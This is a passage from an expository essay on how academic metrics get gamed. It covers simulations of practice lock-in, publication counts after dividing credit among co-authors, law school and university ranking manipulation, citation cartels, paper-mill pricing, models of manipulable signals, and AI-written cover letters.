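Braganza uses the term lock-in for the state in which practices have settled. It persists even though everyone in the simulation values the goal and knows how little her own practice does for it. The table above helps explain why. A competitor at 11.25 degrees would be happier at 22.5 and would serve the goal better. But her metric value would fall from 8.9 to 8.5 while her rivals stayed at 8.9, so she would be more likely to lose her place and less likely to pass on her way of working. Braganza's lock-in applies only to practices. Nobody in the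 simulation can replace the metric, so it can't explain why people keep a bad one.

In the main simulation, competitors can't change their practice, so some of the lock-in is assumed. Braganza therefore ran another version in which they chose their practice as well as their effort. Practices settled almost at once and ended up about twice as far from the metric as in the main simulation. The simpler version gives the same ratio, because someone free to choose would pick 22.5 degrees, where her net benefit is highest. Inherited practices spread according to metric value alone, whereas a person choosing a practice also considers the satisfaction she gets from serving the goal.

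Deliberate choice led people to game the metric in the two-researcher contest, but under selection it partly protects the goal, provided competitors care about the goal and can tell which practices serve it. A scientist who sincerely believes her small samples are adequate would keep using them.

Both simulations hold the rules for success constant. In research, the people who apply the rules may adapt as well. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) models how authors and reviewers influence each other, with a view to AI systems that write and review papers. Authors either explore uncertain ideas or produce work designed for acceptance. Reviewers either check papers carefully or rely on quick signs of quality. In each group, the practice that brings greater rewards spreads.

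Quick reviewing makes work designed for acceptance more rewarding. If that work takes little effort to produce, it adds to reviewers' workload, and they give up more by checking carefully. Suppose authors do better with acceptance-oriented work once more than half of reviews are quick, and reviewers do better with quick reviews once more than 60% of authors produce such work. If 70% of authors in a field already produce such work and 60% of reviews are quick, both shares will rise to 100%, but if they start at 50% and 40%, the same rules will make both fall. Liu and colleagues offer this as a warning about a possible outcome, and their numbers are illustrative, not measured.

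### Longer lists, same output

If selection has favoured scientists who produce papers quickly, each scientist should now be producing more of them. Publication lists have become longer. Smaldino and McElreath cite figures from the French research agency CNRS, where newly hired evolutionary biologists had an average of 12.5 publications in 2005 and 22 in 2013. But longer lists don't necessarily mean that each scientist produces more, because every coauthor can list the same paper. If 100 researchers write 100 papers, the average list has two papers when each paper has two authors and four when each has four, though the total number of papers is the same.

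In *More Papers, Not More Output*, Leibel (2026) separated the two effects using the records of more than 200,000 early-career researchers at Western institutions. The main analysis covers what the 90,735 researchers with the most reliable records published in their first ten years. Leibel divided the credit for each paper among its authors, giving the largest share to the first author and the second largest to the last. On a three-author paper, the shares would be about 61%, 11% and 28%. The table compares researchers who began publishing in 1996–99 with those who began in 2011–14.

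| Field | Papers per researcher | Authors per paper | Output with credit divided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry and materials science | +46% | +62% | +8% |
| Earth and environmental science | +39% | +46% | −4% |
| Engineering | +44% | +47% | −3% |
| Health sciences | +40% | +56% | +1% |
| Life sciences | +22% | +39% | −9% |

Leibel repeated the analysis in 16 ways for each field, varying choices such as the database and the rule for dividing credit. The fall in the life sciences held up, but the rise in chemistry didn't.

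According to Leibel, Smaldino and McElreath's explanation assumes that researchers publish more papers over time and that publishing more means doing each paper less well. The study provides strong evidence against the first assumption, at least for these fields. In the model, output rises almost ninefold as care falls from its starting level to the minimum, and actual output has not risen by anything close to that. The study doesn't test the second assumption, because publication records don't measure how carefully anyone worked. Leibel does point out that researchers can also publish more by joining more teams, without rushing their own work.

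Selection may therefore still be at work, but on how widely researchers collaborate. Committees that count papers without dividing the credit among co-authors favour people with many collaborators, and those people go on to train others. Smaldino and McElreath noted that contributing a little to many projects yields more publications than contributing a lot to a few. Fanelli and Larivière (2016), in *Researchers’ Individual Publication Rate Has Not Increased in a Century*, followed 41,427 researchers who began publishing between 1900 and 1998 and also found no overall rise in output after allowing for co-authors. They suggested that if scientists had responded to the pressure at all, it was mainly by widening their networks, a "virtually cost-free strategy".

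Some of this effort serves more than the metric. Studies now often need more kinds of expertise, and communication is easier. *The changing career paths of PhDs and postdocs trained at EMBL* (2023) found that the number of authors per article more than doubled between 1995 and 2020 among alumni of the European Molecular Biology Laboratory, while the number of articles per researcher didn't change. A wish for longer publication lists may therefore not be why teams in that group grew.

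Researchers could also be taking less care even though output is flat, if they now have less time for research, perhaps because they write more grant applications. Fanelli and Larivière find it hard to believe that papers have become both scarcer and worse. Care could instead have increased, since a typical paper may take more work than it used to.

Leibel's five fields don't include psychology, where low statistical power is a long-standing complaint. Fanelli and Larivière included psychology and found it was one of the few fields where researchers published more papers as first author, though the increase was less than one paper in 15 years. Leibel also mentions a study of leading American sociology departments that found output rose even after allowing for collaboration. The case against the first assumption is therefore weakest in the fields that Smaldino and McElreath had most in mind.

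### Care in psychology

Psychology does offer a more direct test of whether care has declined. From about 2012, psychologists found that many well-known results failed when others repeated the experiments. *One Decade Into the Replication Crisis, How Have Psychological Results Changed?* (Bogdan, 2025) examined 240,355 articles published between 2004 and 2024 and measured the share of significant results that only just met the usual threshold for statistical significance. Such results have held up much less often when others repeated the work. Their share fell in every branch of psychology.

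Larger samples account for part of the improvement. In the Association for Psychological Science's *How Psychological Study Results Have Changed Since the Replication Crisis Began*, Bogdan reports that the median study in social psychology had 80 to 100 participants for most of the decade to 2014 and now has about 250. Cheaper recruitment over the internet may explain some of this increase, but a steady decline in care would have made samples smaller.

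The finding is consistent with selection, because the rules for success changed too. On average, leading psychology journals used to publish weaker results than other journals, and now publish stronger ones. Careful methods may therefore have begun to spread for the same reason careless ones once did. But psychologists were also campaigning for larger samples at the time, so the trend alone can't show how much of the improvement came from selection and how much from people deciding to do better work.

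It is also unclear whether careful work now leads to better jobs. Researchers at the highest-ranked universities tend to publish the weakest results. Bogdan estimates that two-thirds of this link comes from their preference for subtle, expensive topics, where strong results are harder to get. The remaining third is unexplained, and it matters a good deal for selection because these universities train many of the next generation's professors.

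## How universities and researchers raise their scores without serving the goal

A university that wants better-qualified students can improve its teaching and wait for stronger applicants. It can also spend its scholarship money on applicants with high test scores, reject promising ones with low scores, move weaker students into a programme that the ranking doesn't cover, or report false figures. Roughly speaking, each option is further from good education than the one before. Researchers have a similar range of options, from choosing topics that attract citations quickly to buying authorship of a paper they didn't work on.

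### Law schools and the median student

American law schools compete in an annual ranking by the magazine *U.S. News & World Report*. The sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder studied its effects for their book *Engines of Anxiety*, which they discuss in Good Authority's *Law school administrators would like al-Qaeda to go after U.S. News* (2016). They did more than 200 in-depth interviews, mostly with deans, other administrators and students. At the time, a school's score depended 40% on surveys of its reputation, 25% on how selective its admissions were, 20% on how many graduates found jobs, and 15% on its resources.

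Administrators described moving money to whatever raised these figures. Schools sent glossy brochures to academics at other law schools, who would be filling in the reputation survey. They gave more scholarships to applicants with high scores on the LSAT, the law school entrance test, which left less for applicants who needed the money. Careers staff tracked down graduates to ask whether they had jobs, which took time they could have spent helping students find work.

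The ranking also affected whom schools admitted. It used the median LSAT score of the entering class, so a small difference in scores near the median can matter more than a large one below it. Suppose a school's median is 160 and it has one place left. An applicant with 162 helps to hold the median up and one with 158 pulls it down, so the school has a reason to take the first even if everything else in the second one's application is better. But if the choice is between applicants with 158 and 145, the ranking gives the school no reason to prefer either.

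Some schools raised their median score without changing whom they taught. In a full-time class of 201, the median is the score of the student in 101st place. If the school moves the 40 lowest scorers to a part-time programme that the ranking ignores, the median rises to the score of the student in 81st place. Students who transferred in for their second year didn't count either, so a school could reject an applicant and accept her as a transfer a year later. U.S. News began including part-time students in 2009, so moving students to part-time programmes no longer helped, but transfers still didn't count. Some schools also gave their own unemployed graduates temporary jobs, and some asked professors to take leave in the spring because the ranking counted teachers in the autumn.

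The interviews are good evidence that schools used these methods, because administrators were describing conduct that reflected badly on their own profession. They are weaker evidence of how much the ranking changed what schools did. Many administrators disliked the ranking and had a reason to blame it for decisions they would have made anyway, and law schools would probably compete for high scorers to some extent without it. Some of the effort also helped students. For example, a careers office that has to report how many graduates found work may get better at helping them find it.

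### Two universities that reported false figures

A university can also report a better number without actually moving any students to the evening class, because U.S. News relies heavily on what the former college president Colin Diver calls "unaudited, self-reported data".

Michael Thaddeus, a mathematics professor at Columbia University, opened *An Investigation of the Facts Behind Columbia's U.S. News Ranking* (2022) with Diver's remark. Columbia had climbed from 18th in 1988 to 2nd in the ranking published in 2021. Thaddeus checked the figures behind the rise against Columbia's own class listings, faculty web pages and reports to the government. The table draws on the full report and his executive summary.

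| Measure | What Columbia told U.S. News | What Thaddeus found |
|---|---|---|
| Full-time share of non-medical faculty | 96.5% | About 74.1% |
| Students per faculty member | 6 | Between 8 and 11 |
| Undergraduate classes with fewer than 20 students | 82.5% | Between 63% and 67% |
| Full-time faculty with the highest degree in their field | 100% | At most 96% |

Thaddeus also questioned Columbia's reported spending on teaching, which the ranking rewards. He argued that the total seemed to include the cost of treating patients at the university's medical centre. Counting patient care as teaching would be a reclassification, like calling a weak student part-time, but on a much larger scale.

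Mary Boyce, Columbia's provost, announced that the university would not submit data to U.S. News in 2022 while it reviewed its figures. That September, she conceded that Columbia had used "outdated and/or incorrect methodologies" for class sizes and faculty degrees, the local site I Love the Upper West Side reported. U.S. News ranks universities whether or not they cooperate, so it used other data and put Columbia 18th, its lowest place since 1988, according to TaxProf Blog (2022). In 2025 Columbia agreed to pay $9 million to settle a students' lawsuit over the figures.

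U.S. News had changed the source of its data as well as correcting errors, so the fall of 16 places doesn't show how much the false figures had raised Columbia's rank. Thaddeus didn't think the new position meant anything. He told a reporter that it would be ridiculous to conclude that Columbia was now worse than Cornell but better than Berkeley (remarks repeated in Fortune, 2022).

Prosecutors showed that false reporting at Temple University in Philadelphia was deliberate. According to FOX 29's *Former Temple business dean sentenced in rankings scandal*, Moshe Porat, dean of the Fox School of Business from 1996 to 2018, and two subordinates sent U.S. News false information about students' test scores and work experience, among other things. The school's online MBA ranked first in the country four years in a row. Its part-time MBA rose from 53rd in 2014 to 7th in 2017, its highest position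 according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States v. Moshe Porat*. More students enrolled, and the school's revenue grew.

U.S. News took Temple's online MBA off its list in 2018, after the school admitted to errors, and Porat lost his job. In November 2021 a jury convicted him of wire fraud and conspiracy. Prosecutors said he had deceived applicants, students and donors into paying for a top-ranked school (U.S. Attorney's Office, *Former Temple Business School Dean Convicted of Fraud*). The judge sentenced him to 14 months in prison and three years of supervised release and fined him $250,000. Temple paid legal settlements. Porat's appeals ended in June 2025, when the Supreme Court declined to hear his case (The Philadelphia Inquirer, *Supreme Court won’t review the fraud conviction of former dean of Temple*, 2025).

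Porat's sentence was heavy, but very few people have faced one like it. A dean deciding whether to slightly misreport a number would also have to consider how likely anyone is to notice. Columbia's figures had been public for years before one of its own professors looked into them.

### Citations in Italy

Databases compute citation counts, so a researcher can't easily report a false one. But she can raise her count by citing her own papers, or by citing a colleague who then cites her. Each citation takes one line in a reference list.

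A 2010 Italian law required anyone who wanted to become a professor to qualify nationally first. In the sciences, candidates generally had to exceed two of three thresholds, based on their numbers of papers and citations and their h-index (the largest number h for which a researcher has h papers with at least h citations each). At first, the evaluation agency set each threshold at the median for people in the field who already held the rank the candidate wanted. A candidate's chances therefore depended on other researchers' counts as well as her own.

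Baccini, De Nicolao and Petrovich (2019), in *Citation gaming induced by bibliometric evaluation*, looked for signs that Italian researchers had responded. They defined a country's *inwardness* as the share of citations to its papers that come from the country itself. If Italian papers receive 1,000 citations, 200 of them from papers with Italian authors, inwardness is 20%. If Italians then add 143 citations to one another's work and nothing else changes, inwardness rises to 343 out of 1,143, or 30%. The measure includes both self-citation and mutual citation and can't be used to distinguish between them.

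Baccini and colleagues compared Italy with the other wealthy countries in the G10 from 2000 to 2016. Italy's inwardness had followed a similar trend to its neighbours' before the reform but rose faster afterwards. By 2016, Italy had the highest inwardness of any European country in the comparison, both overall and in a large majority of research fields. They conclude that the trend strongly suggests widespread strategic citing.

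A rise in inwardness can have innocent causes. One is joining more international teams, because a paper's citations count as coming from Italy even if it has one Italian author and nine foreign ones. This explanation fits poorly here, since Italian researchers collaborated abroad less than their European colleagues. Italians might also have turned to subjects of mainly national interest, but they would have had to do so in most fields at about the same time. Growth in the number of Italian papers is harder to dismiss, because it adds Italian reference lists, and some of the increase in inwardness would have followed even if nobody had changed how they cite.

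*Exposing Citation Gaming and its Institutional Causes*, an announcement by the study's funder, the Institute for New Economic Thinking, overstates the evidence when it describes the reform as a natural experiment confirming that such evaluation immediately corrupts researchers' behaviour. Only one country in the comparison had this reform, and its universities were also losing funding in those years. National totals also can't show whether the researchers who needed citations were the ones who added them.

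Records of individuals are better for that purpose. Abramo, D'Angelo and Grilli (2021), in *The effects of citation-based research evaluation schemes on self-citation behavior*, followed more than 15,000 Italian professors. After allowing for how much each had published and with whom, they found that self-citation rates rose by 9.5% on average after the reform, and that the increase depended on how much a professor stood to gain. This supports the idea that the rules changed how people cite, but it also suggests that most professors changed their habits only modestly and that the larger national figures partly reflect other causes.

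The inflated citation counts also made Italy look better. In Times Higher Education's *The Italian miracle is an illusion*, Baccini and colleagues quote a 2018 report that credits the evaluation system's indicators with a "gradual convergence towards higher standards" in Italian universities. They think much of the improvement in Italy's citation record came from changes in how researchers cited. An agency that has chosen a metric has little reason to check whether scores rose for that reason.

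### Journals that cite each other

Journals compete on their *impact factor*. This is the number of citations in one year to anything the journal published in the previous two years, divided by the number of articles it published in those two years. A journal with 100 articles and 150 citations has an impact factor of 1.5. If an editor persuades someone to write a review that cites all 100 articles, the impact factor rises to 2.5.

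The company that publishes impact factors looks for journals that cite themselves too much, so an editor who wants to raise a journal's score is better off placing a review that cites it in another journal. Two journals can each publish a review that cites the other without raising their own self-citations. The pattern is even harder to see when three or four journals take part. Researchers call such groups *citation cartels*, and the publisher of impact factors calls the practice *citation stacking*.

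In 2013 Thomson Reuters, which then published journal impact factors, withheld those of 14 journals for citation stacking. *Brazilian citation scheme outed* (Van Noorden, 2013) reported on four of them, all Brazilian medical journals that had published articles containing hundreds of citations to one another's recent papers. One of the editors, Mauricio Rocha-e-Silva, explained that a government agency graded Brazilian graduate programmes by the impact factors of the journals in which their students published. Good papers therefore went to foreign journals, and Brazilian journals couldn't raise their impact factors without them. The editors had first asked the agency to change its rules, without success.

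Suspending a journal's score is a serious punishment if its authors need that score, but a suspension usually lasts only a year or two. In most years, the publisher of the scores suspends at most a few dozen journals out of many thousands. It looks for unusual concentrations of citations, so a ring that spreads its citations thinly over many journals is more likely to go unnoticed.

Some journals don't try to gain citations. *Weekend reads* (2026), from the watchdog site Retraction Watch, drew attention to 20,000 journals that advertise dubious "impact factors".

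### What a place on a paper costs

When an appointment depends on a metric, raising that metric is worth money to the candidate. Suppose a promotion is worth $20,000 to a hospital doctor, and one more paper would raise her chance of getting it by 5 percentage points. She would gain by paying up to $1,000 for the paper. If her rivals also buy papers, buying one may only restore her original chance, but she would be worse off if she were the only one who didn't.

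Businesses called *paper mills* serve this demand by producing manuscripts, often with invented data, and selling places in the list of authors. Richardson, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *The entities enabling scientific fraud at scale are large, resilient, and growing*, cite a survey of medical residents in south-west China in which 46.7% admitted to buying or selling papers, writing them for others or having others write theirs.

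Suppliers make it cheaper to inflate scores, which can leave everyone worse off. In Hennessy and Goodhart's example, each person inflates an item by 2 and ends up 2 worse off. If a supplier halves the cost of inflating by any given amount, each person inflates by 4 and ends up 4 worse off, and still gains no advantage over the others.

For *BuyTheBy*, Richardson, Hong and Abalkina (2026) collected 18,710 advertisements from seven such businesses, based in seven countries from India to Latvia. They downloaded three sellers' Telegram messages and saved pages from the other four sellers' websites.

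| Place in the list of authors | Median advertised price |
|---|---|
| First | $788 |
| Second | $676 |
| Third | $570 |
| Fourth | $560 |
| Fifth | $420 |

A paper with five authors would bring in about $3,000 at these prices. First authorship ranges from under $60 to over $5,600, and prices seem to depend partly on what academics in each country can afford.

These businesses mainly sell the metric. About two-thirds of the advertisements mention Scopus, one of the two large databases that universities use to decide which journals count. Four of the seven sellers never name the journal, but they often give its approximate rank and the database that covers it. One Indian seller also offers textbooks, patents and awards. In the second half of 2022, it cut its price for the first-author position on a textbook from about $180 to about $84.

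An advertised price doesn't show that a sale took place, and the advertisements aren't a random sample, because the researchers chose sellers whose advertisements were easy to download. Sellers can also mislead researchers. One Russian seller added 17,763 fake contracts to its website after realising that researchers were watching it. The researchers recognised the fakes because the purchase button didn't work.

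*Opening Pandora's box* (Pirelli, 2026) compared sellers' offers for more than 4,000 titles or topics, posted on over 200 social media channels, with the proceedings of conferences run by the engineering society IEEE. It found 2,062 matching papers at 366 conferences, with more than 7,500 authors from 56 countries. At the worst-affected conference, nearly a quarter of the papers matched an offer. Some matches could wrongly implicate the authors, because sellers often copy topics from papers already in print. But many of the papers also had odd combinations of authors and suspicious citations, and an unusual number had exactly six authors.

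### Editors and brokers

A mill's customers want a published paper, so the mill needs journals that will accept its papers. Richardson and colleagues looked for cooperative editors at *PLOS ONE*, a very large journal that names the editor responsible for each paper. For each of its 18,329 editors, they calculated how many retracted papers, and how many papers criticized on the website PubPeer, the editor would have accepted by chance given the years the editor worked. They flagged 45 editors who had accepted far more than chance would explain.

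Those 45 editors handled 1.3% of the journal's papers but 30.2% of the papers it later retracted. More than half of them had also written papers that the journal retracted. One group of editors, working in four countries, sent most of their own submissions to each other. Poor judgement or a troubled field wouldn't explain why they chose one another, although either could lead an honest editor to accept many bad papers.

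Other businesses act as brokers between authors and journals. Richardson and colleagues followed one called the Academic Research and Development Association, or ARDA, whose website lists journals in which it can guarantee publication. Using archived copies of the site, they found that the list grew from 14 journals in January 2018 to 86 in March 2024. Many papers in these journals had nothing to do with the journal's subject, such as one on roasting hazelnuts in a journal about HIV and AIDS care.

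Databases sometimes remove a journal that behaves like this, and universities then stop giving credit for publishing in it. Scopus covered 39 of the journals on the broker ARDA's list in 2020 and later removed 13 of them, compared with about one in 200 of all the journals it covered that year. In May 2021 ARDA dropped a group of journals that Scopus had recently removed, then later added new ones and kept its customers.

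Richardson and colleagues then assembled a list of 32,786 papers that experts suspect came from paper mills and compared the growth in such papers with the growth of science as a whole. The right-hand column is calculated from the doubling times.

| Type of paper | Time to double | Growth over ten years at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| All papers | 15 years | 1.6 times |
| Papers with comments on PubPeer | 3.6 years | 7 times |
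| Retracted papers | 3.3 years | 8 times |
| Suspected paper-mill products | 1.5 years | 100 times |

The last row needs caution because people have been looking much harder for mill products in recent years, and better detection would increase the number of suspects even if the number of fakes stayed the same. Richardson and colleagues accept that fraud on this scale may always have existed. They also can't tell which papers came from businesses and which from groups of academics doing each other favours. But most experts think the great majority of mill products are still undetected, so the list probably understates their number.

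Punishment has not kept up with paper mills. Scopus and Web of Science each remove around a hundred journals a year, about a tenth of the number that publish suspected mill products. Journals have retracted fewer than three in ten of the suspected papers that Richardson and colleagues could trace. Publishers also catch some before publication, about 1,000 submissions a month according to a report for their trade association described in Times Higher Education's *‘Unseen’ efforts to catch paper mill outputs bear fruit* (2026).

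Cancer research seems to have a particularly large share of paper mill papers. *Machine learning based screening of potential paper mill publications in cancer research* (2026) trained a program to recognise the wording of known mill papers and ran it on about 2.6 million cancer papers, of which it flagged 9.87%. The program had classified 91% of test papers correctly, but because most papers are genuine, even a low error rate could produce many false flags. If it wrongly flagged only one genuine paper in twenty, about half of the flagged papers would be genuine.

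Fake papers do the most harm when other people rely on them. *Beyond genuine collaboration* cites an estimate that only about 0.15% of systematic reviews, which doctors use to decide on treatments, directly cite a retracted paper from a paper mill. That is somewhat encouraging, but reviews could be relying on many more mill papers that nobody has retracted.

### Renting a scientist

Universities can pay to raise their scores. The Shanghai ranking, one of the best-known lists of the world's universities, bases a fifth of each university's score on how many of its researchers appear on a list of the most highly cited. Hiring or training such researchers is slow and expensive, but it is much cheaper to pay someone who works elsewhere to name the university as an employer.

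*Saudi Universities Offer Cash in Exchange for Academic Prestige* (Bhattacharjee, 2011) described contracts in which King Abdulaziz University in Jeddah offered prominent foreign scientists $72,000 a year for a part-time post. The scientists had to spend only a few weeks a year there, but they also had to add the university to their entry on the list of highly cited researchers. Supporters said the visitors gave advice and started joint projects, and some may well have done so. The listing requirement is harder to defend because it does not improve the advice.

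The Shanghai ranking later stopped counting second affiliations, and some scientists began naming a Saudi university first. In 2023 *El País* reported that the University of Córdoba in Spain had suspended one of its most cited chemists, Rafael Luque, for 13 years without pay. He held a full-time post at Córdoba while listing King Saud University in Riyadh as his main affiliation. Under the new rule, a scientist could raise a Saudi university's score only by taking credit away from the university that paid his salary.

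Paying a scientist for an affiliation serves the goal less than choosing students by their test scores, because the scientist does the same research in the same laboratory and only the listed affiliation changes. If the contract is real, though, the arrangement need not involve a false statement, which is one reason universities have been able to advertise such posts openly.

### One citation, several beneficiaries

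The participants in these schemes are judged by different metrics, and what raises one often raises others. Suppose a mill sells a paper to Ana and includes a citation to a paper it sold to Ben last year. This raises Ben's citation count and the impact factor of the journal that published his paper, and it may raise his university's ranking. The mill can also charge more for its next paper in that journal, because the impact factor is higher. Nobody has to organise these shared gains, or even know about them. Ben's university is pleased with his citations and has no particular reason to ask where they came from.

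The statistician Adrian Barnett and his colleagues found signs of this arrangement in cancer research. They ran the screening program described above on 33,159 papers in 20 high-impact journals and flagged about one in eight. The flagged papers received 50% to 100% more citations than the others in the first few years after publication, according to Rediff's *Study Uncovers Widespread Citation Manipulation By Research Paper Mills* (2026), and most of those citations came from other flagged papers. Barnett thinks that mills cite their own earlier papers, so a dishonest researcher who buys a paper also gets high citations, Xu (2026) reported in the newspaper *China Science Daily*.

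The journals benefited too. At two of them, *Molecular Cancer* and the *Journal of Experimental & Clinical Cancer Research*, flagged papers supplied 57% of the citations that Barnett's team counted. The team estimated that these citations raised the second journal's two-year citation rate, a measure similar to the impact factor, by 10% to 21% a year. Its publisher said it was reviewing the findings. There is no evidence that the editors arranged this, and they would have benefited whether or not they knew about it.

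Adam Day, whose company Clear Skies analyses publishing data, pointed to earlier work showing that the program sometimes flags genuine papers. Barnett replied that a few mistakes wouldn't change the overall pattern in such a large sample. That answers only part of the objection, because the program flags papers by their wording, and genuine papers with similar wording are often on the same narrow topic, where researchers would naturally cite one another. But flagged papers had fewer readers and fewer online visits than other papers. A popular topic should bring a paper more readers as well as more citations, so the low readership is the best evidence that many of the citations came from people who had not read the work.

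There is independent evidence that paper mills cite themselves. The German review *Scientific fraud and dubious publication practices* describes an analysis of 416 papers that journals retracted in 2022. More than 90% came from three Chinese mills, and over 40% of their citations went to one another's papers. The review also describes *citation mills*, which sell citations without a paper attached.

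By the time anyone acts, most of those who gained have already been rewarded. The database company Clarivate put the journal *Bioengineered* on hold in 2024 and removed it from Web of Science in May 2025, and the journal's publisher stopped taking new papers that July. *Bioengineered retracts 119 more papers as investigation continues* (Retraction Watch, 2026) reports that the journal retracted another 119 papers in October 2026, more than two years after the hold began. A doctor who bought one of those papers to get a promotion may have been promoted years earlier.

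## What a ranking still reveals once everyone targets it

A hiring committee may know about all these tricks and still have to rank its applicants. The ranking's usefulness depends on which applicants inflated their scores and by how much.

Suppose two researchers have true qualities of 10 and 8. If each adds 3 to her score by gaming the metric, the scores are 13 and 11. The better researcher still comes first by the same margin, so the only loss is the effort spent on gaming. But if the better one adds 3 and the other adds 6, the scores are 13 and 14, and a committee going by the scores would choose the weaker researcher.

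Inflation damages a ranking through the difference between competitors, not the total. In Hennessy and Goodhart's model, everyone inflates by the same amount, so the statistician can subtract it and recover the honest scores. But if the researchers' honest scores are 10 and 8 and they add 3 and 6, the reported scores are 13 and 14. Subtracting the average inflation of 4.5 from both leaves 8.5 and 9.5, still in the wrong order. If both had added 30, the order would have been right.

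### Unequal gamers

*Muddled Information* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019) models competitors who differ in two ways. A competitor's *natural action* here is the score she would get if she weren't trying to impress anyone. Her *gaming ability*, which can stand for skill or willingness to cheat, determines how easily she can raise that score. Users of the score want to know the natural action, but they see only the final score, which reflects both.

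A simple version of the model appears in Frankel and Kartik (2019), *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*. In slightly different notation, let q be a competitor's quality (her natural score) and g her gaming ability. Adding b to her score costs her b²/(2g). For each extra point on the score, users raise their estimate of her quality by w, and each point on their estimate is worth s to her. The letter s stands for the stakes. She does best to add swg, so her score is

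q + swg.

If sw is 1 and the two researchers have gaming abilities of 3 and 6, they add 3 and 6 points to their scores, and the weaker researcher ranks first. If sw were 0.5, they would add 1.5 and 3, and their scores of 11.5 and 11 would put them in the right order. The gap in gaming ability is the same in both cases, but it affects the scores less when the researchers have less reason to game.

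Users who know about the gaming will give the score less weight, which lowers w. Frankel and Kartik's main result is that, under fairly general conditions, higher stakes leave users knowing less about quality even after this adjustment.

When gaming ability is unrelated to quality, raising the stakes makes the score less informative about quality. If the score instead stayed at least as informative, users would give it at least as much weight, so the stakes times the weight, sw, would rise. Competitors would then inflate their scores more, and the gap between good and bad gamers would widen. That would make the score less informative, which is a contradiction.

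The table shows the equilibrium when quality and gaming ability follow separate bell curves of equal width. The weight users give the score equals the share of variation in scores that comes from quality.

| Stakes (s) | Weight on the score (w) | Spread of inflation, compared with spread of quality | Chance that the higher of two scores belongs to the better competitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 100% |
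| 0.625 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 85% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 75% |
| 10 | 0.2 | 2 | 65% |

Stakes can rise just because more people start using a score. If only lenders use a credit score and the stakes are 2, its weight is 0.5. If four other groups, such as landlords and insurers, start using it and each cares about it as much as the lenders do, the stakes rise to 10 and the weight falls to 0.2. The lenders now have worse information, although they have changed nothing. Frankel and Kartik describe this as a new kind of externality, a harm that one user of a score imposes on the others.

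Even at stakes of 10, the score is more informative than a coin toss. It never becomes worthless in this model, because users would then ignore it and nobody would game it. That protection disappears when a fixed number of places go to the top scorers, because someone gets the post however little the committee trusts the scores. *Paying for Quality vs. Paying for Rank* (Gans and Kominers, 2026) analyses such rank contests, in which the incentive to game the scores does not depend on how much anyone trusts them. That incentive is weaker when scores are more spread out, because each extra point then moves a contestant past fewer rivals.

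The effect of gaming also depends on who is good at it. If the better researcher adds 6 and the weaker one adds 3, the scores are 16 and 11, and gaming has widened the gap. If weaker competitors tend to be better at gaming, a high score can become a sign of lower quality. According to a formula in Frankel and Kartik's 2020 slides on the second paper, this can happen when the correlation between quality and gaming ability is −0.5 and inflation varies more than twice as much as quality. Users who were free to respond would stop rewarding high scores before that point, but an agency bound by a published formula might keep rewarding them.

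### Signals that cost able people less

An older model gives more reason for optimism about what effort can reveal. In 1973 the economist Michael Spence argued that education could help employers identify able workers even if it taught nothing useful, as long as able people found it easier. A *signal* in this sense is something people spend effort or money on to show a quality that others can't see.

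For example, suppose employers pay each worker an amount equal to the ability they think she has, and each unit of the signal costs her 1 divided by her actual ability. Abilities range upwards from zero. In equilibrium, a worker with ability 10 produces 50 units and a worker with ability 8 produces 32. The table shows what would happen if either produced the other's amount.

| Ability | Units of signal | Cost | Pay | Net gain |
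|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50 | 5 | 10 | 5 |
| 10 | 32 | 3.2 | 8 | 4.8 |
| 8 | 50 | 6.25 | 10 | 3.75 |
| 8 | 32 | 4 | 8 | 4 |

No worker gains by copying another's signal, so employers can work out each worker's ability exactly, but every worker spends half her pay on the signal. If pay doubled, workers would produce twice as much of the signal and still spend half their pay on it, and employers could still work out each worker's ability. In Frankel and Kartik's model, by contrast, higher stakes make the signal less informative.

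*How Wasteful is Signaling?* shows that the share wasted in such a model depends mainly on how much easier the signal is for able people. If the signal's cost fell with the square of ability, workers would waste a third of their pay instead of half. Competition for a fixed prize raises the share. Under the simplest assumptions, ten people signalling for one prize waste 90% of its value, the same share as in a Tullock contest with ten competitors. Unlike in the Tullock contest, the most able person always wins.

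A metric can therefore be very wasteful and still rank people correctly, if better competitors can reliably raise it with less effort. Extra checks on an experiment may meet this condition, since a careful researcher probably finds them easier. Splitting a study into two papers doesn't meet it, because a mediocre researcher can do that as easily as a good one.

### Cover letters after ChatGPT

New technology can make a signal easy for everyone to produce. Language models did this to cover letters, and two research teams studied the effects on Freelancer.com, where employers post short jobs and workers bid for them.

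*Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) measured how closely workers tailored their applications to each coding job. Before language models were common, an application one standard deviation more tailored than average improved a worker's chances of being hired as much as lowering her bid by $26, on jobs where bids ran from $30 to $250. Employers had good reason to value tailoring, because it took effort and workers who made that effort were more likely to complete the job. After workers adopted language models, employers valued tailoring much less, and it no longer predicted whether a hired worker would finish the job.

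In *Signaling in the Age of AI*, Cui, Dias and Ye (2025) studied the website's own letter-writing tool, introduced in April 2023 for workers on certain paid plans. Workers who had previously written poorly tailored letters gained most. The correlation between tailoring and getting a reply from the employer fell by 52%. It also fell for letters that workers wrote without the tool, since employers couldn't tell which letters had been written with it. The tool may not be the only cause, because GPT-4 came out a month earlier, but both made tailored letters easier to write.

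*Labor market signals* (2026) also found that language models improved weaker applicants' letters most. The improvement didn't win them more interviews, because it was mostly in standard passages that mattered less to recruiters.

The loss of information is well supported, but its effect on who gets hired is less certain. Galdin and Silbert simulated a market in which applications reveal nothing about ability, and found that employers hired the ablest fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. Cui and colleagues found no change in overall hiring, wages or job completion after the tool arrived. Employers in their data had started relying more on workers' reputation scores, which employers in the simulation could also see. Galdin and Silbert estimate that reputation and other visible characteristics explain only about 3% of the differences in ability, so the scores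 were probably a poor replacement for informative applications. Job completion is also a crude measure of ability, because a mediocre programmer can finish a job too.

### The h-index and scientific awards

In *The h-index is no longer an effective correlate of scientific reputation*, Koltun and Hafner (2021) used Scopus and Google Scholar to trace the publications of 1,000 highly cited researchers in each of four fields (biology, computer science, economics and physics). The Scopus data alone covered 1.3 million articles and 102 million citations. Koltun and Hafner then matched the researchers to 1,848 honours, from Nobel Prizes to membership of national academies, though about three-quarters of the researchers had none.

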